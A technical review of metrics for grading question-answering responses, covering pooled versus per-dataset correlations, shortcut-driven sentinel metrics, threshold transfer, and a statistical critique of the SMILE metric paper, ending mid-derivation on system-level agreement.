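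For lists, the best metric depends on whether order matters. Token F1 ignores order, which is correct for the members of a band but not for the winners of a race. ROUGE-L and containment are sensitive to order, so they suit the race winners but can wrongly penalise a reordered list of band members. None of these metrics accounts for whether a list must be complete. A response with three of four required names has a token F1 of 0.86 out of 1, though a grader who wants all four would reject it.

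Judging differences in specificity requires knowledge about the world. If the reference is "metal" and the response is "aluminum foil", the response is correct and more precise, but string metrics give it no credit. An embedding metric may give it some credit, but may give similar credit to a different material. If the reference is a full date, the question determines whether the year alone is enough. LLM judges have the best chance of handling these cases correctly, although the one in *Beyond Case Law* was often too strict about detail.

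### Evidence from longer answers

The best-known test of metrics on wordy answers is *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha et al., 2023), from the early days of chat models. It used 1,200 responses from four models of that period to questions from three text benchmarks. Two graduate students graded each response, and a third settled disagreements. The graders accepted 961 responses, or 80%.

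| Metric | Average score, right responses | Average score, wrong responses | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Token F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

Apart from the LLM judges, recall agreed with the graders better than every other metric, including BEM (rho 0.54), containment (0.53) and BERTScore (0.32). BERTScore is at some disadvantage because its scores hardly ever tie, which limits its rho to about 0.69 here. Recall did better than token F1 because token F1 penalises correct responses for extra words. Of the 448 correct responses with a token F1 of 0.3 or less, 61% said more than the reference did. At a threshold of 0.5, token F1 must reject more than half of correct responses, since their median score was 0.33. The paper states in one place that it rejects 39%, but that is evidently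 the share it accepts.

A drawback of recall is that its average score for wrong responses is more than twice that of token F1. Recall also ranks systems differently. On Natural Questions, FiD, which had learned the short style of the references, scored 53.9 on token F1, while GPT-3.5 scored 16.2. On recall, FiD scored 54.5 and GPT-3.5 scored 58.0.

Dixit and colleagues provide newer evidence, from audio. Four models answered questions about sound recordings, and five crowd workers marked each response right or wrong. The researchers divided the responses into five types. Two were for questions with yes-or-no references and questions with one-word references, and the other three were equal groups of the remaining responses, sorted by length. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human scores on a test set of about 8,000 responses, and its last column is the unweighted average across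 the five types. FENSE is an audio captioning metric that compares sentence embeddings.

| Metric | Yes or no | One word | Short | Medium | Long | All pooled | Average of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| FENSE | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| LLM judge | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
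| AURA | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

AURA, the researchers' own metric, combines an LLM judge's mark with a check of whether the recording supports the response. For the check, a language model turns the question and response into a statement, such as "A dog is barking", and an embedding model compares the statement with the recording.

The overlap metrics do much worse on medium and long responses than on short ones, though ROUGE-L does worst on the medium group. They do about as badly on yes-or-no questions, where the models often gave a description when the reference answer was one word. Grouping responses by length doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the groups also differ in their questions, the models that wrote the responses, and probably their base rates. The LLM judge's correlation with human judgement also falls, from 0.47 for short responses to 0.39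 for long ones, which suggests that long responses are harder to grade by any method.

Changing a judge's prompt can also improve its scoring of one answer style while worsening its scoring of another. When Dixit and colleagues added one graded example to a judge's prompt, its correlation with human judgement rose from 0.60 to 0.77 on yes-or-no questions but fell from 0.46 to 0.37 on short responses. The overall correlation rose slightly, so reporting it alone would have hidden the loss.

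### Pooling responses from different datasets

FENSE's pooled correlation of 0.18 is lower than its correlation on any of the five types. METEOR has a higher pooled correlation than FENSE, although FENSE's correlation is higher on four of the types. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the statistical term Simpson's reversal for such conflicts between pooled and case-by-case comparisons.

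Pooling datasets can create or destroy a correlation between a metric and human judgement. In an invented example, a metric gives every response on dataset A a token F1 of 0.9, and humans accept 90% of the responses. On dataset B, it gives every response 0.2, and humans accept 50%. Within each dataset, the correlation is undefined because the score is constant, so it can't distinguish right responses from wrong ones. Pooling the two datasets produces a positive correlation because dataset A has both the higher score and the higher acceptance rate.

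To see what happens when the datasets are combined, one can split the covariance of the metric's scores *x* and the human scores *y* into two parts. Let *w<sub>g</sub>* be the share of the responses that come from dataset *g*:

$$\operatorname{cov}(x,y) = \sum_g w_g \operatorname{cov}_g(x,y) + \sum_g w_g(\bar{x}_g-\bar{x})(\bar{y}_g-\bar{y})$$

The first sum measures agreement within the datasets, and is 0 here. The second measures whether datasets with higher average metric scores also have higher acceptance rates. With equal sizes, the averages are 0.55 for the metric and 0.70 for the humans, so the second sum is ½ × 0.35 × 0.20 + ½ × (−0.35) × (−0.20) = 0.07. The standard deviations are 0.35 and √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.458, and the pooled correlation is

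$$r = \frac{0.07}{0.35 \times 0.458} \approx 0.44$$

If the metric instead gives 0.2 on dataset A and 0.9 on dataset B, the correlation becomes −0.44, although the metric is equally useless in both cases. The size of the gap between the scores makes no difference, since scores of 0.31 and 0.30 would also produce a correlation of 0.44. The mix of responses does matter, and the correlation falls to 0.35 if dataset A supplies 90% of them.

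Other statistics have the same problem. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau-b are also 0.44 here, because both sets of scores take only two values. The AUROC is 0.50 within each dataset but 0.74 for the pooled data, because most right responses come from A and most wrong ones from B.

Answer style easily produces such gaps. Yes-or-no questions may be easy for models, so human judges accept most of the responses, but wordy responses get low overlap scores against one-word references. This would lower the pooled correlation even for a metric that ranks responses sensibly within each question type, and it is a plausible explanation for FENSE's result.

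Pooled correlation shows how well a higher score predicts a right response in this particular mixture of responses, which matters to anyone applying one threshold to all kinds of questions. Benchmark users usually want to know how well the metric separates right responses from wrong ones on a given benchmark, and the average of within-dataset correlations shows this. Dixit and colleagues write that AURA's correlation is 2.2 times that of the best existing metric, METEOR. This is true of the pooled figures, but when correlations are averaged over types, the best existing metric apart from LLM judges is FENSE, and AURA's correlation is 1.8 times that of FENSE.

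Averaging correlations has weaknesses too, because correlations are noisy on small datasets and undefined when all the scores are the same. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, propose a compromise for machine translation. They take every pair of translations of the same text, calculate the differences in metric and human scores, and compute one Pearson correlation over all these differences. For groups of equal size, this gives the same result as subtracting each group's average from its scores and correlating what remains. The method removes the second sum in the formula above but still uses all the data at once.

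### Correlation from features unrelated to quality

In the example, a program that read only the dataset's name could have produced the metric's scores. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) deliberately built similar programs for machine translation and called them sentinel metrics. They trained three models to predict human ratings of translations, each with essential information missing. One was given only the translation under test, one only the reference translation, and one only the source text, which meant it could not judge the translation.

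The test used data from the 2023 round of a yearly competition between translation metrics, in which many systems translate the same texts. *Ties Matter* (2023) explains that researchers can correlate all the scores at once, or calculate a correlation for each source text or each system and average the results. When Perrella and colleagues pooled all the Chinese-to-English scores, the source-only sentinel ranked fourth, ahead of well-established metrics. It fell to last place when they grouped the scores by source text, because it gives every translation of a text the same score. GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge based on GPT-4, rose from seventh to a tie for first.

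The sentinel does well on pooled data because some texts are harder to translate than others. Long sentences, for instance, tend to get worse translations, so a model can predict low ratings from length alone. Real metrics may have learned the same shortcut. XCOMET-Ensemble, one of the top metrics, almost never scored a translation of over 400 characters above 0.9, although human raters considered many of these perfect or nearly so. Its scores correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel's (0.75) than with human ratings (0.65). Some of that similarity may come from the two models' shared design and training data.

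DiIanni and Deutsch found the same pattern in English-to-German data from 2024, where the source-only sentinel had a pooled correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.20 for BERTScore and 0.15 for BLEU. Grouping by source text did not remove every shortcut. The sentinel given only the translation still had an average correlation of 0.30 within groups, because a reader can spot clumsy writing without knowing the original.

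Question answering has similar shortcuts. A program that reads only the question could learn that models often fail at counting and seldom fail at yes-or-no questions. One that reads only the response could learn that refusals are usually marked wrong. Researchers could include such programs as baselines, or at least report how well response length alone correlates with the human verdicts. Grouping by question is harder than in translation because verdicts are usually either right or wrong. If four systems each answer 90% of questions correctly, with independent errors, all four get the same verdict on 66% of the questions, and those questions can't be used to test how well a metric ranks responses. Grouping by dataset or answer type is more practical, but questions within each group still differ in difficulty.

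### Why thresholds do not transfer

When a single threshold decides which responses count as correct, differences in answer style cause errors. If the reference is one word, a correct nine-word response that contains it has a token F1 of only 0.20. If the reference and response are both full sentences, a wrong response can score 0.67, as in the example of the cat and the dog. A threshold low enough to accept the first response therefore also accepts the second. The threshold that gives the highest raw agreement also depends on the share of responses that are correct.

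Frias (2026) measured this effect for embeddings in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, using 80 pairs of statements that either agreed or conflicted. Half the pairs had similar wording and half had different wording. Across nine embedding set-ups and two tasks, the best cosine similarity threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between the similarly and differently worded pairs. LlamaIndex, a software library for building language model applications, includes an answer grader with a default threshold of 0.8. On these texts, it accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

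Frias tried to fix this by letting the threshold vary with word overlap. Balanced accuracy was 0.75 on the texts used to fit the rule but 0.53, barely better than chance, on texts from a separate source. The samples are small and the texts are not ordinary benchmark responses, so the exact figures may not carry over. A threshold can also fail when the embedding model changes, even if the texts stay the same. Cao found that one family of models gave cosines between 0.6 and 1 to sentence pairs that people considered unrelated, while most other models gave them cosines between 0.2 and 0.8.

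### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to report results by answer type. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests graders on 250 questions for each of four answer types. Every question has one right and one wrong response, so a grader that accepts everything or rejects everything is correct 50% of the time.

| Grader | Numbers | Formulas | Multiple choice | Text | Average | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
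| Math-Verify, a rule-based program | 85.6% | 75.6% | 55.0% | 51.6% | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 90.8% | 93.2% | 72.6% |

Math-Verify, a rule-based program, grades numbers adequately but does little better than chance on text. A sample of mostly numerical questions would make the two graders look similar, and the average alone would not show where Math-Verify is safe to use. Breaking results down by type would show this, but it requires more human grading because each type needs enough responses for a usable estimate.

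The last column shows what can happen without a balanced sample. Math-Verify beats GPT-4o on the hard set, but only 29% of the set's 1,000 responses are right. Rejecting every response would have scored 70.9%, so strict graders have an advantage. Yan and colleagues also selected the set from responses on which five other LLM judges disagreed, so it contains more of the cases that are difficult for LLM judges. Math-Verify's higher score therefore doesn't mean that it grades ordinary responses better.

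Extracting a short answer before grading reduces the influence of response length. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the final answer from each solution to an olympiad mathematics benchmark and compare it with the reference, and the results nearly matched human grading. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) removes a model's reasoning before the judges see the response, and records which method produced each verdict. For multiple-choice questions, it excludes responses from which neither a program nor a judge can extract a choice. This avoids penalizing unusual formatting, but it can raise the accuracy of a model that often fails to commit to an answer.

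Extracting the answer from a response can also introduce errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, by up to 10 points. Extraction also discards any false statements in the rest of the response, and it doesn't resolve differences in synonyms, units or specificity.

Another approach is to rewrite the reference as a sentence that answers the question, as Kendre and colleagues did for *SMILE*. For word overlap, this replaces one error with another. In the earlier example about the conversion rate, the reference "8" becomes "The conversion rate for Event is 8". A response with the same wording now gets a token F1 of 1.00 instead of 0.29. But the wrong response "The conversion rate for Event is 18" rises from 0 to 0.83, and the bare answer "8" falls from 1.00 to 0.29. Rewriting the response as well, as Dixit and colleagues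 do for AURA's audio check, would restore the bare answer's full score, but the wrong one would still get 0.83. The method is therefore more promising for metrics that can pick out the words that matter.

Matching samples is the most thorough remedy. Because *VerifyBench* pairs a right and a wrong response to each question, a program that reads only the question cannot do better than chance. Researchers can extend this to length by using four responses per question: short and right, long and right, short and wrong, long and wrong. Frias applied the same design to wording, and AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, or from no better than chance to fairly good. In an unmatched sample, where conflicting statements had similar wording and agreeing ones had different wording, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests, so the embeddings seemed to get every comparison in those tests backwards.

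A matched sample doesn't have the proportions of a real benchmark, so its overall agreement figure predicts little. Its error rates can still be combined in the right proportions. Let *w<sub>s</sub>* be the share of responses with style *s* on the benchmark, *p<sub>s</sub>* their base rate, σ<sub>s</sub> the share of right responses that the metric rejects, and λ<sub>s</sub> the share of wrong responses that it accepts. The expected raw agreement is

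$$\sum_s w_s\left[\,p_s(1-\sigma_s) + (1-p_s)(1-\lambda_s)\right]$$

Suppose a metric rejects 5% of short right responses and 40% of long ones, and accepts 10% of wrong responses of either length. If 80% of the responses of each length are right, the metric agrees with humans on 94% of short responses and 66% of long ones. Its expected agreement is then 91% on a benchmark where 90% of the responses are short, and 69% on one where 90% are long. These predictions assume that the error rates for each length stay the same on the new benchmark, which researchers can check by grading a small sample of its responses.

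## A comparison across text, images and video: the SMILE study

Few studies test the same metrics in the same way on text, image and video questions. Kendre and colleagues did so to evaluate SMILE, a metric they designed as an alternative to LLM judges that needs less computation. They released the paper in November 2025, and the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in January 2026. The abstract calls SMILE "highly correlated with human judgments and computationally lightweight". SMILE certainly needs little computation, but it is much less certain that the metric agrees with people better than an LLM judge does, because the main test has only 25 responses from each of nine datasets.

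### How SMILE computes a score

SMILE combines a comparison of whole sentences with a search for the key words of the answer:

1. Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, reads the question and the reference answer and rewrites the reference as a short sentence. This happens once per benchmark, before any grading.
2. An embedding model makes one embedding for the rewritten reference and one for the response. Their cosine similarity is the sentence score, *s*<sub>s</sub>.
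3. The same model compares the original reference with phrases from the response. The closest phrase determines the keyword score, *s*<sub>k</sub>. SMILE can also include a check for an exact match.
4. A weighted average of the two scores gives the result:

$$\text{SMILE} = w\,s_s + (1-w)\,s_k, \qquad w = 0.3$$

The formula in the paper has an extra factor of one half, which would cap the score at 0.5, although the text gives a range of 0 to 1. The factor must be a mistake. With it, no response could score above 0.67, the threshold for counting as correct, yet SMILE accepted 67% of the responses on TGIF. A constant factor would not change the correlations.

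The table applies the formula to the question about the conversion rate, whose reference answer is "8". The similarity values are invented, except for the value of 1 for identical texts.

| Response | Right? | Sentence score | Keyword score | SMILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversion rate for Event is 8 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | yes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| The conversion rate for Event is 18 | no | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
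| It rose from 8 to 12 | no | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The keyword score lets SMILE reject "18" even though the sentence is almost identical to the rewritten reference. But a response that contains the reference word for word gets 0.7 from the keyword score alone, which is above the threshold. SMILE therefore accepts wrong responses that mention the reference in passing, as containment does. It should do better than containment on correct responses that word the answer differently. SMILE's clean-up also removes punctuation, including decimal points.

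### The responses and the human grades

A different model answered the questions for each medium. Qwen2.5 answered the video questions, which came from TGIF, MSVD and MSRVTT. LLaVA 1.5 7B, an older image model, answered questions from TextVQA (writing in photographs), DocVQA and POPE (yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph). GPT-4o answered the text questions, which came from MRQA, a collection of reading-comprehension datasets, and from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts.

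Four of the researchers graded the 225 responses, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71. They decided each label by majority vote and broke ties at random.

The graders accepted a response only if the reference confirmed it. When the reference was "man", they treated "person" as unclear, which later counted as wrong. They also ignored additional statements, true or false. If the reference was "Coca-Cola", they marked a response correct if it named the brand and then made claims about its sales. These rules suit the keyword score, which also checks only for the answer. An LLM judge that penalises false additions would disagree with these graders, but might agree with others.

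None of the metrics, including the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o judges, saw an image or a video.

### The correlations with human grades

The table gives Pearson correlations with the human grades for some of the metrics. Each metric except containment appears twice, once with the original references and once with the sentences that Llama wrote. BLEURT is a metric trained on human ratings of translations.

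| Metric | References | TGIF | MSVD | MSRVTT | TextVQA | DocVQA | POPE | MRQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | original | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| METEOR | original | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| | rewritten | 0.62 | 0.45 | −0.31 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
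| Sentence-BERT | original | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.16 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| | rewritten | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| BLEURT | original | −0.10 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.71 | −0.49 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| | rewritten | 0.69 | 0.52 | −0.09 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5 judge | original | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
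| | rewritten | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o judge | original | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| | rewritten | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| SMILE | original | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| | rewritten | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

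Kendre and colleagues average these correlations instead of pooling the responses, which avoids the distortions described in the previous section. But recomputing the averages shows that they dropped the minus signs first. BLEURT's correlation of −0.49 on POPE means that it tended to score wrong responses higher than right ones, yet it raises BLEURT's average as much as +0.49 would. The correlation for exact match is undefined on six datasets, so its published average of 0.118 covers only the other three.

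The next table averages the signed correlations for each kind of question and for all nine datasets.

| Metric | References | Video | Images | Text | Signed average | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | original | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| METEOR | original | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| | rewritten | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.226 | 0.306 |
| BLEURT | original | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.246 | 0.378 |
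| | rewritten | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.330 | 0.351 |
| GPT-4o judge | original | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| | rewritten | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| SMILE | original | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.761 | 0.761 |
| | rewritten | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.790 | 0.790 |

GPT-4o and SMILE have no negative correlations, so the missing signs don't affect the comparison between them. GPT-4o leads on video and images with either kind of reference, and SMILE's higher overall average comes entirely from text. With rewritten references, their overall averages differ by only 0.006.

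The signs do matter for another conclusion in the paper, that rewriting the references never helps the older metrics. With rewritten references, BLEURT's published average falls from 0.378 to 0.351, but its signed average rises from 0.246 to 0.330. Rewriting lowers the correlation of all six word-overlap and embedding metrics on the three text datasets but raises all six on POPE, probably because a one-word reference such as "no" has little in common with a full-sentence response. Kendre and colleagues give examples from TGIF and POPE in which a rewritten reference leads these metrics to overrate a bad response, but on those two datasets the metrics mostly did better with rewritten references.

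### How much 25 responses can show

With 25 responses, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.59 to 0.91, so most of the differences between SMILE and GPT-4o on single datasets could easily be due to chance. Averaging over nine datasets reduces the uncertainty, but the overall difference of 0.078 with original references still has a margin of about ±0.09 if the two metrics' sampling errors are independent. The errors are probably related, since both metrics scored the same responses, and that would narrow the margin somewhat. The difference of 0.006 with rewritten references is negligible either way.

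The text datasets are even less informative because they contain so few wrong responses. Only certain correlations are possible with 25 right-or-wrong labels, and the published correlations for containment and the embedding metrics are consistent with 2 wrong responses on MRQA, 3 on HotpotQA and 5 on MuSiQue. SMILE's entire lead on text therefore depends on samples with ten wrong responses in total.

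When nearly all responses are right, a single verdict can greatly change the correlation. The table compares this effect on a sample like MRQA's and on a balanced one, for a judge that gives right-or-wrong verdicts.

| The judge's mistakes | 23 right, 2 wrong | 13 right, 12 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rejects one right response | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Accepts one wrong response | 0.69 | 0.92 |
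| Makes both mistakes | 0.46 | 0.84 |

GPT-4o's results on MRQA show this instability. Its correlation with human grades was 0.29 using the original references and 0.94 using the rewritten ones, although the responses and grades were the same. GPT-3.5's correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.39. GPT-4o's low correlation with the original references there also accounts for most of SMILE's overall lead with those references. Without MRQA, SMILE averages 0.748 and GPT-4o averages 0.732, which reduces the lead from 0.078 to 0.017.

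### SMILE's lead on Kendall's tau-b

SMILE's lead looks more convincing on Kendall's tau-b, which the paper also reports. With rewritten references, SMILE averages 0.729 and GPT-4o 0.638. But tau-b depends on how often a metric gives two responses the same score, and this seems to differ between the metrics.

HotpotQA shows the problem most clearly. Its 25 responses form 300 pairs, of which only 22 × 3 = 66 contain one right and one wrong response. A metric that never gives two responses the same score can therefore reach at most

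$$\tau_b = \frac{66}{\sqrt{66 \times 300}} \approx 0.469$$

BLEURT has a tau-b of 0.469 with the original references, so it apparently ranked every right response above every wrong one. SMILE's tau-b is 0.765, which is possible only if many of its scores are tied. On MuSiQue its tau-b is 1, which requires all right responses to share one score and all wrong responses to share another. SMILE's raw scores can't have been that uniform, because its Pearson correlation on the same responses is 0.950 rather than 1. The researchers probably rounded or grouped SMILE's scores before ranking them, but not BLEURT's.

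Tau-b also puts GPT-4o's scores from 0 to 5 at a disadvantage. If GPT-4o gives some right responses a 4 and others a 5, its tau-b falls even when every wrong response scores lower, a problem that AUROC would have avoided. This disadvantage may explain why GPT-4o's Pearson correlation on MRQA with rewritten references is 0.944 but its tau-b is only 0.614.

### Different models for different kinds of question

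Even with larger samples, the design could not show how the kind of question affects a metric. The text, image and video responses came from different models, which differ in accuracy and phrasing. On the complete test sets, GPT-4o judged 92% of the MRQA responses correct but only 19% of the DocVQA ones. The reference answers also differ, from "yes" and "no" in POPE to numbers and names in DocVQA.

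SMILE's high correlations on text might therefore reflect how GPT-4o answers, the small number of wrong responses, or the text questions themselves. The comparison with the GPT-4o judge is especially hard to interpret on text, because GPT-4o was grading its own responses and may have favoured them. MRQA had only two wrong responses, so accepting just one of them would lower the judge's correlation considerably.

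Testing several models on every benchmark would have made it possible to separate these effects. GPT-4o accepts images as well as text, so it could at least have answered both the text and the image questions.

### The larger test on text questions

Kendre and colleagues also tested SMILE on EVOUNA, a collection of graded responses to Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which they call QA-Eval. They used responses from two OpenAI models. For each model, EVOUNA has 3,020 responses to Natural Questions and 1,938 to TriviaQA. If they used all of these, the confidence interval for a correlation of 0.76 on TriviaQA is only about 0.74 to 0.78.

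The LLM judges used a different prompt in this comparison, with instructions to extract the key facts from the reference and the response, compare the facts, and give a score from 0 to 5. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human labels. The paper calls the newer answering model GPT-4o, but EVOUNA predates GPT-4o and contains responses from ChatGPT-4.

| Responses | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4o judge | SMILE |
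|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.478 | 0.831 | 0.829 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.572 | 0.898 | 0.889 |
| ChatGPT-4, Natural Questions | 0.413 | 0.783 | 0.786 |
| ChatGPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.440 | 0.774 | 0.760 |
| Average | 0.476 | 0.821 | 0.816 |

This result is the best evidence for SMILE, because a model with 355 million parameters practically matched GPT-4o on a large set of responses graded by people who had no part in designing SMILE. But it also casts doubt on the small test, where SMILE led GPT-4o on text by 0.92 to 0.58. That lead disappears here, although the new prompt and the different answering models may explain part of the change.

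The choice of prompt probably also helped SMILE. Kendre and colleagues write that the LLM judges did worse with the extraction prompt than with the original one, which implies that GPT-4o's correlation with human judgement was above 0.821 when it used the original prompt. SMILE does have the advantage of not needing a prompt when it grades, whereas a user who picks a poor prompt for GPT-4o may get worse results without noticing.

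EVOUNA's labels are also based on the reference answers. SMILE cannot recognise a true answer that is missing from the reference list, so it would probably agree less with the factual labels that Feng and colleagues collected for some of the same responses.

### Which parts of SMILE matter

To see what each part contributes, the researchers removed or replaced parts of SMILE and repeated the test on the 225 responses.

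| Version | Video | Images | Text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SMILE | 0.650 | 0.823 | 0.896 | 0.790 |
| Keyword score only | 0.628 | 0.775 | 0.941 | 0.782 |
| Sentence score only | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.249 | 0.415 |
| Original references only | 0.639 | 0.722 | 0.921 | 0.761 |
| GPT-3.5 rewrites the references | 0.636 | 0.802 | 0.930 | 0.790 |
| Embedding model 20 times larger | 0.647 | 0.824 | 0.947 | 0.806 |

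The paper's table must have swapped the labels of the keyword-only and sentence-only versions, because according to the text the keyword score does well alone and the sentence score does not. The figures that should be labelled sentence-only also resemble those of Sentence-BERT with rewritten references, which does much the same calculation and averages 0.47 on video, 0.46 on images and 0.15 on text.

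With the labels corrected, the keyword score alone does almost as well as the two scores combined. Adding the sentence score raises the average by 0.008, far less than the sampling error, and lowers the result on text. The keyword score also uses the original reference, so a metric based only on that score wouldn't need a language model to rewrite anything. It would be similar to containment, but would accept a phrase with a similar meaning in place of the exact words. Containment averages 0.590 on the same responses, so accepting similar phrases appears to be SMILE's most valuable idea.

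The weight *w* makes little difference for values up to 0.5. Above that, the average correlation falls steadily as the sentence score counts for more. The good result is therefore unlikely to depend on the exact choice of 0.3.

### GPT-4o as a substitute for human graders

People graded only 25 responses per dataset, so the researchers used GPT-4o as the standard on the full test sets. For each metric, the table gives the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between the answering model's accuracy as measured by the metric and as judged by GPT-4o.

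| Metric | Video | Images | Text | All nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 11.6 | 4.0 | 12.3 | 9.3 |
| SMILE | 13.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 6.7 |

SMILE has the smallest overall gap of all the metrics, and Kendre and colleagues call it a "drop-in replacement" for GPT-4o. That description is fair for text, but on video and images simple containment is closer to GPT-4o than SMILE is. Replacing GPT-4o with SMILE lowers Qwen2.5's measured accuracy on MSVD from 65.7% to 41.6% and raises it on MSRVTT by 13 points.

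The other metrics have much larger gaps mostly because the common threshold of 0.67 fits their score ranges poorly. A separate threshold for each metric would have made the comparison fairer.

A small gap between SMILE and GPT-4o doesn't establish that SMILE is accurate either. GPT-4o's correlation with the human grades averaged 0.683 using the original references, so SMILE may be right where the two differ. Two metrics can also give the same accuracy while accepting different responses, if their disagreements cancel out.

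### The case for a cheap metric

Grading the TGIF test set once with GPT-4o cost about $12. Developers can afford that for a finished model, but they also test checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved during training, to decide which to keep. Testing ten checkpoints on nine benchmarks of that size would cost about $1,080, and testing those from a second training run would double the bill. SMILE runs on the developers' own hardware at almost no extra cost, and they can reuse the rewritten references for each test.

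To show that this works, the researchers compared two checkpoints of the video model that performed similarly on TGIF. SMILE, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 all rated the same one higher, whereas Sentence-BERT rated the other higher. But METEOR also agreed with GPT-4o, and a random choice would do so half of the time. There were no human grades to show which checkpoint was better. A convincing test would need many pairs of checkpoints, including some that people had ranked.

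A team can also store SMILE's embedding model and rerun it unchanged, as with GEM. SMILE reports its two scores separately and shows which words in the response came closest to the reference, so a developer can see why a response failed without relying on a judge's explanation.

Other papers also argue for cheap metrics. *PEDANTS* (2024) criticises the field's reliance on slow and expensive LLM graders, while acknowledging that these graders correlate better with human judgement than older metrics do. Yue, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *QAEval*, report that an evaluator with 0.6 billion parameters beat GPT-4o. Such results may not carry over to other responses, as PEDANTS did worse than containment in the test by Feng and colleagues.

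The researchers acknowledge several limits of SMILE. It doesn't use the passage, image or video, so it can miss errors that are only apparent from the context, and a badly rewritten reference can distort its score. They tested it only on short factual answers. They also list questions that require combining several facts as unexplored, although HotpotQA and MuSiQue consist of such questions and SMILE's correlations were highest on those two datasets.

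## From agreement on single answers to rankings of systems

Kendre and colleagues tried SMILE on two checkpoints to find out which one was better, not whether each response was right. Most people use benchmarks this way. To test a metric for this purpose, researchers can average its scores for each system and compare the averages, or the ranking they produce, with those from human judgements. This comparison measures system-level agreement. Most of the tests described so far measured answer-level agreement, which concerns individual responses. A metric can have high agreement at one level and low agreement at the other.

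### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose system A answers 70% of questions correctly and system B answers 75%. A crude metric accepts 70% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones from either system. A better metric accepts only 5% of wrong responses. It also accepts 95% of A's correct responses, which are short, but only 80% of B's, because they are long.

| | System A | System B |
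|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 75% |
| Crude metric: score | 58% | 60% |
| Crude metric: agreement with humans | 70% | 70% |
| Better metric: score | 68.0% | 61.3% |
| Better metric: agreement with humans | 95% | 84% |

The crude metric misjudges three responses in ten but ranks the systems correctly. The better metric misjudges about one in ten and ranks them the wrong way round. To see why, let *p* be a system's true accuracy, and let σ and λ again be the shares of correct responses rejected and wrong responses accepted. The expected score is

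$$m = p(1-\sigma) + (1-p)\lambda$$

For system B and the better metric, this is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.6125. If σ and λ are the same for both systems, the difference between their scores is

$$m_B - m_A = (1-\sigma-\lambda)(p_B - p_A)$$

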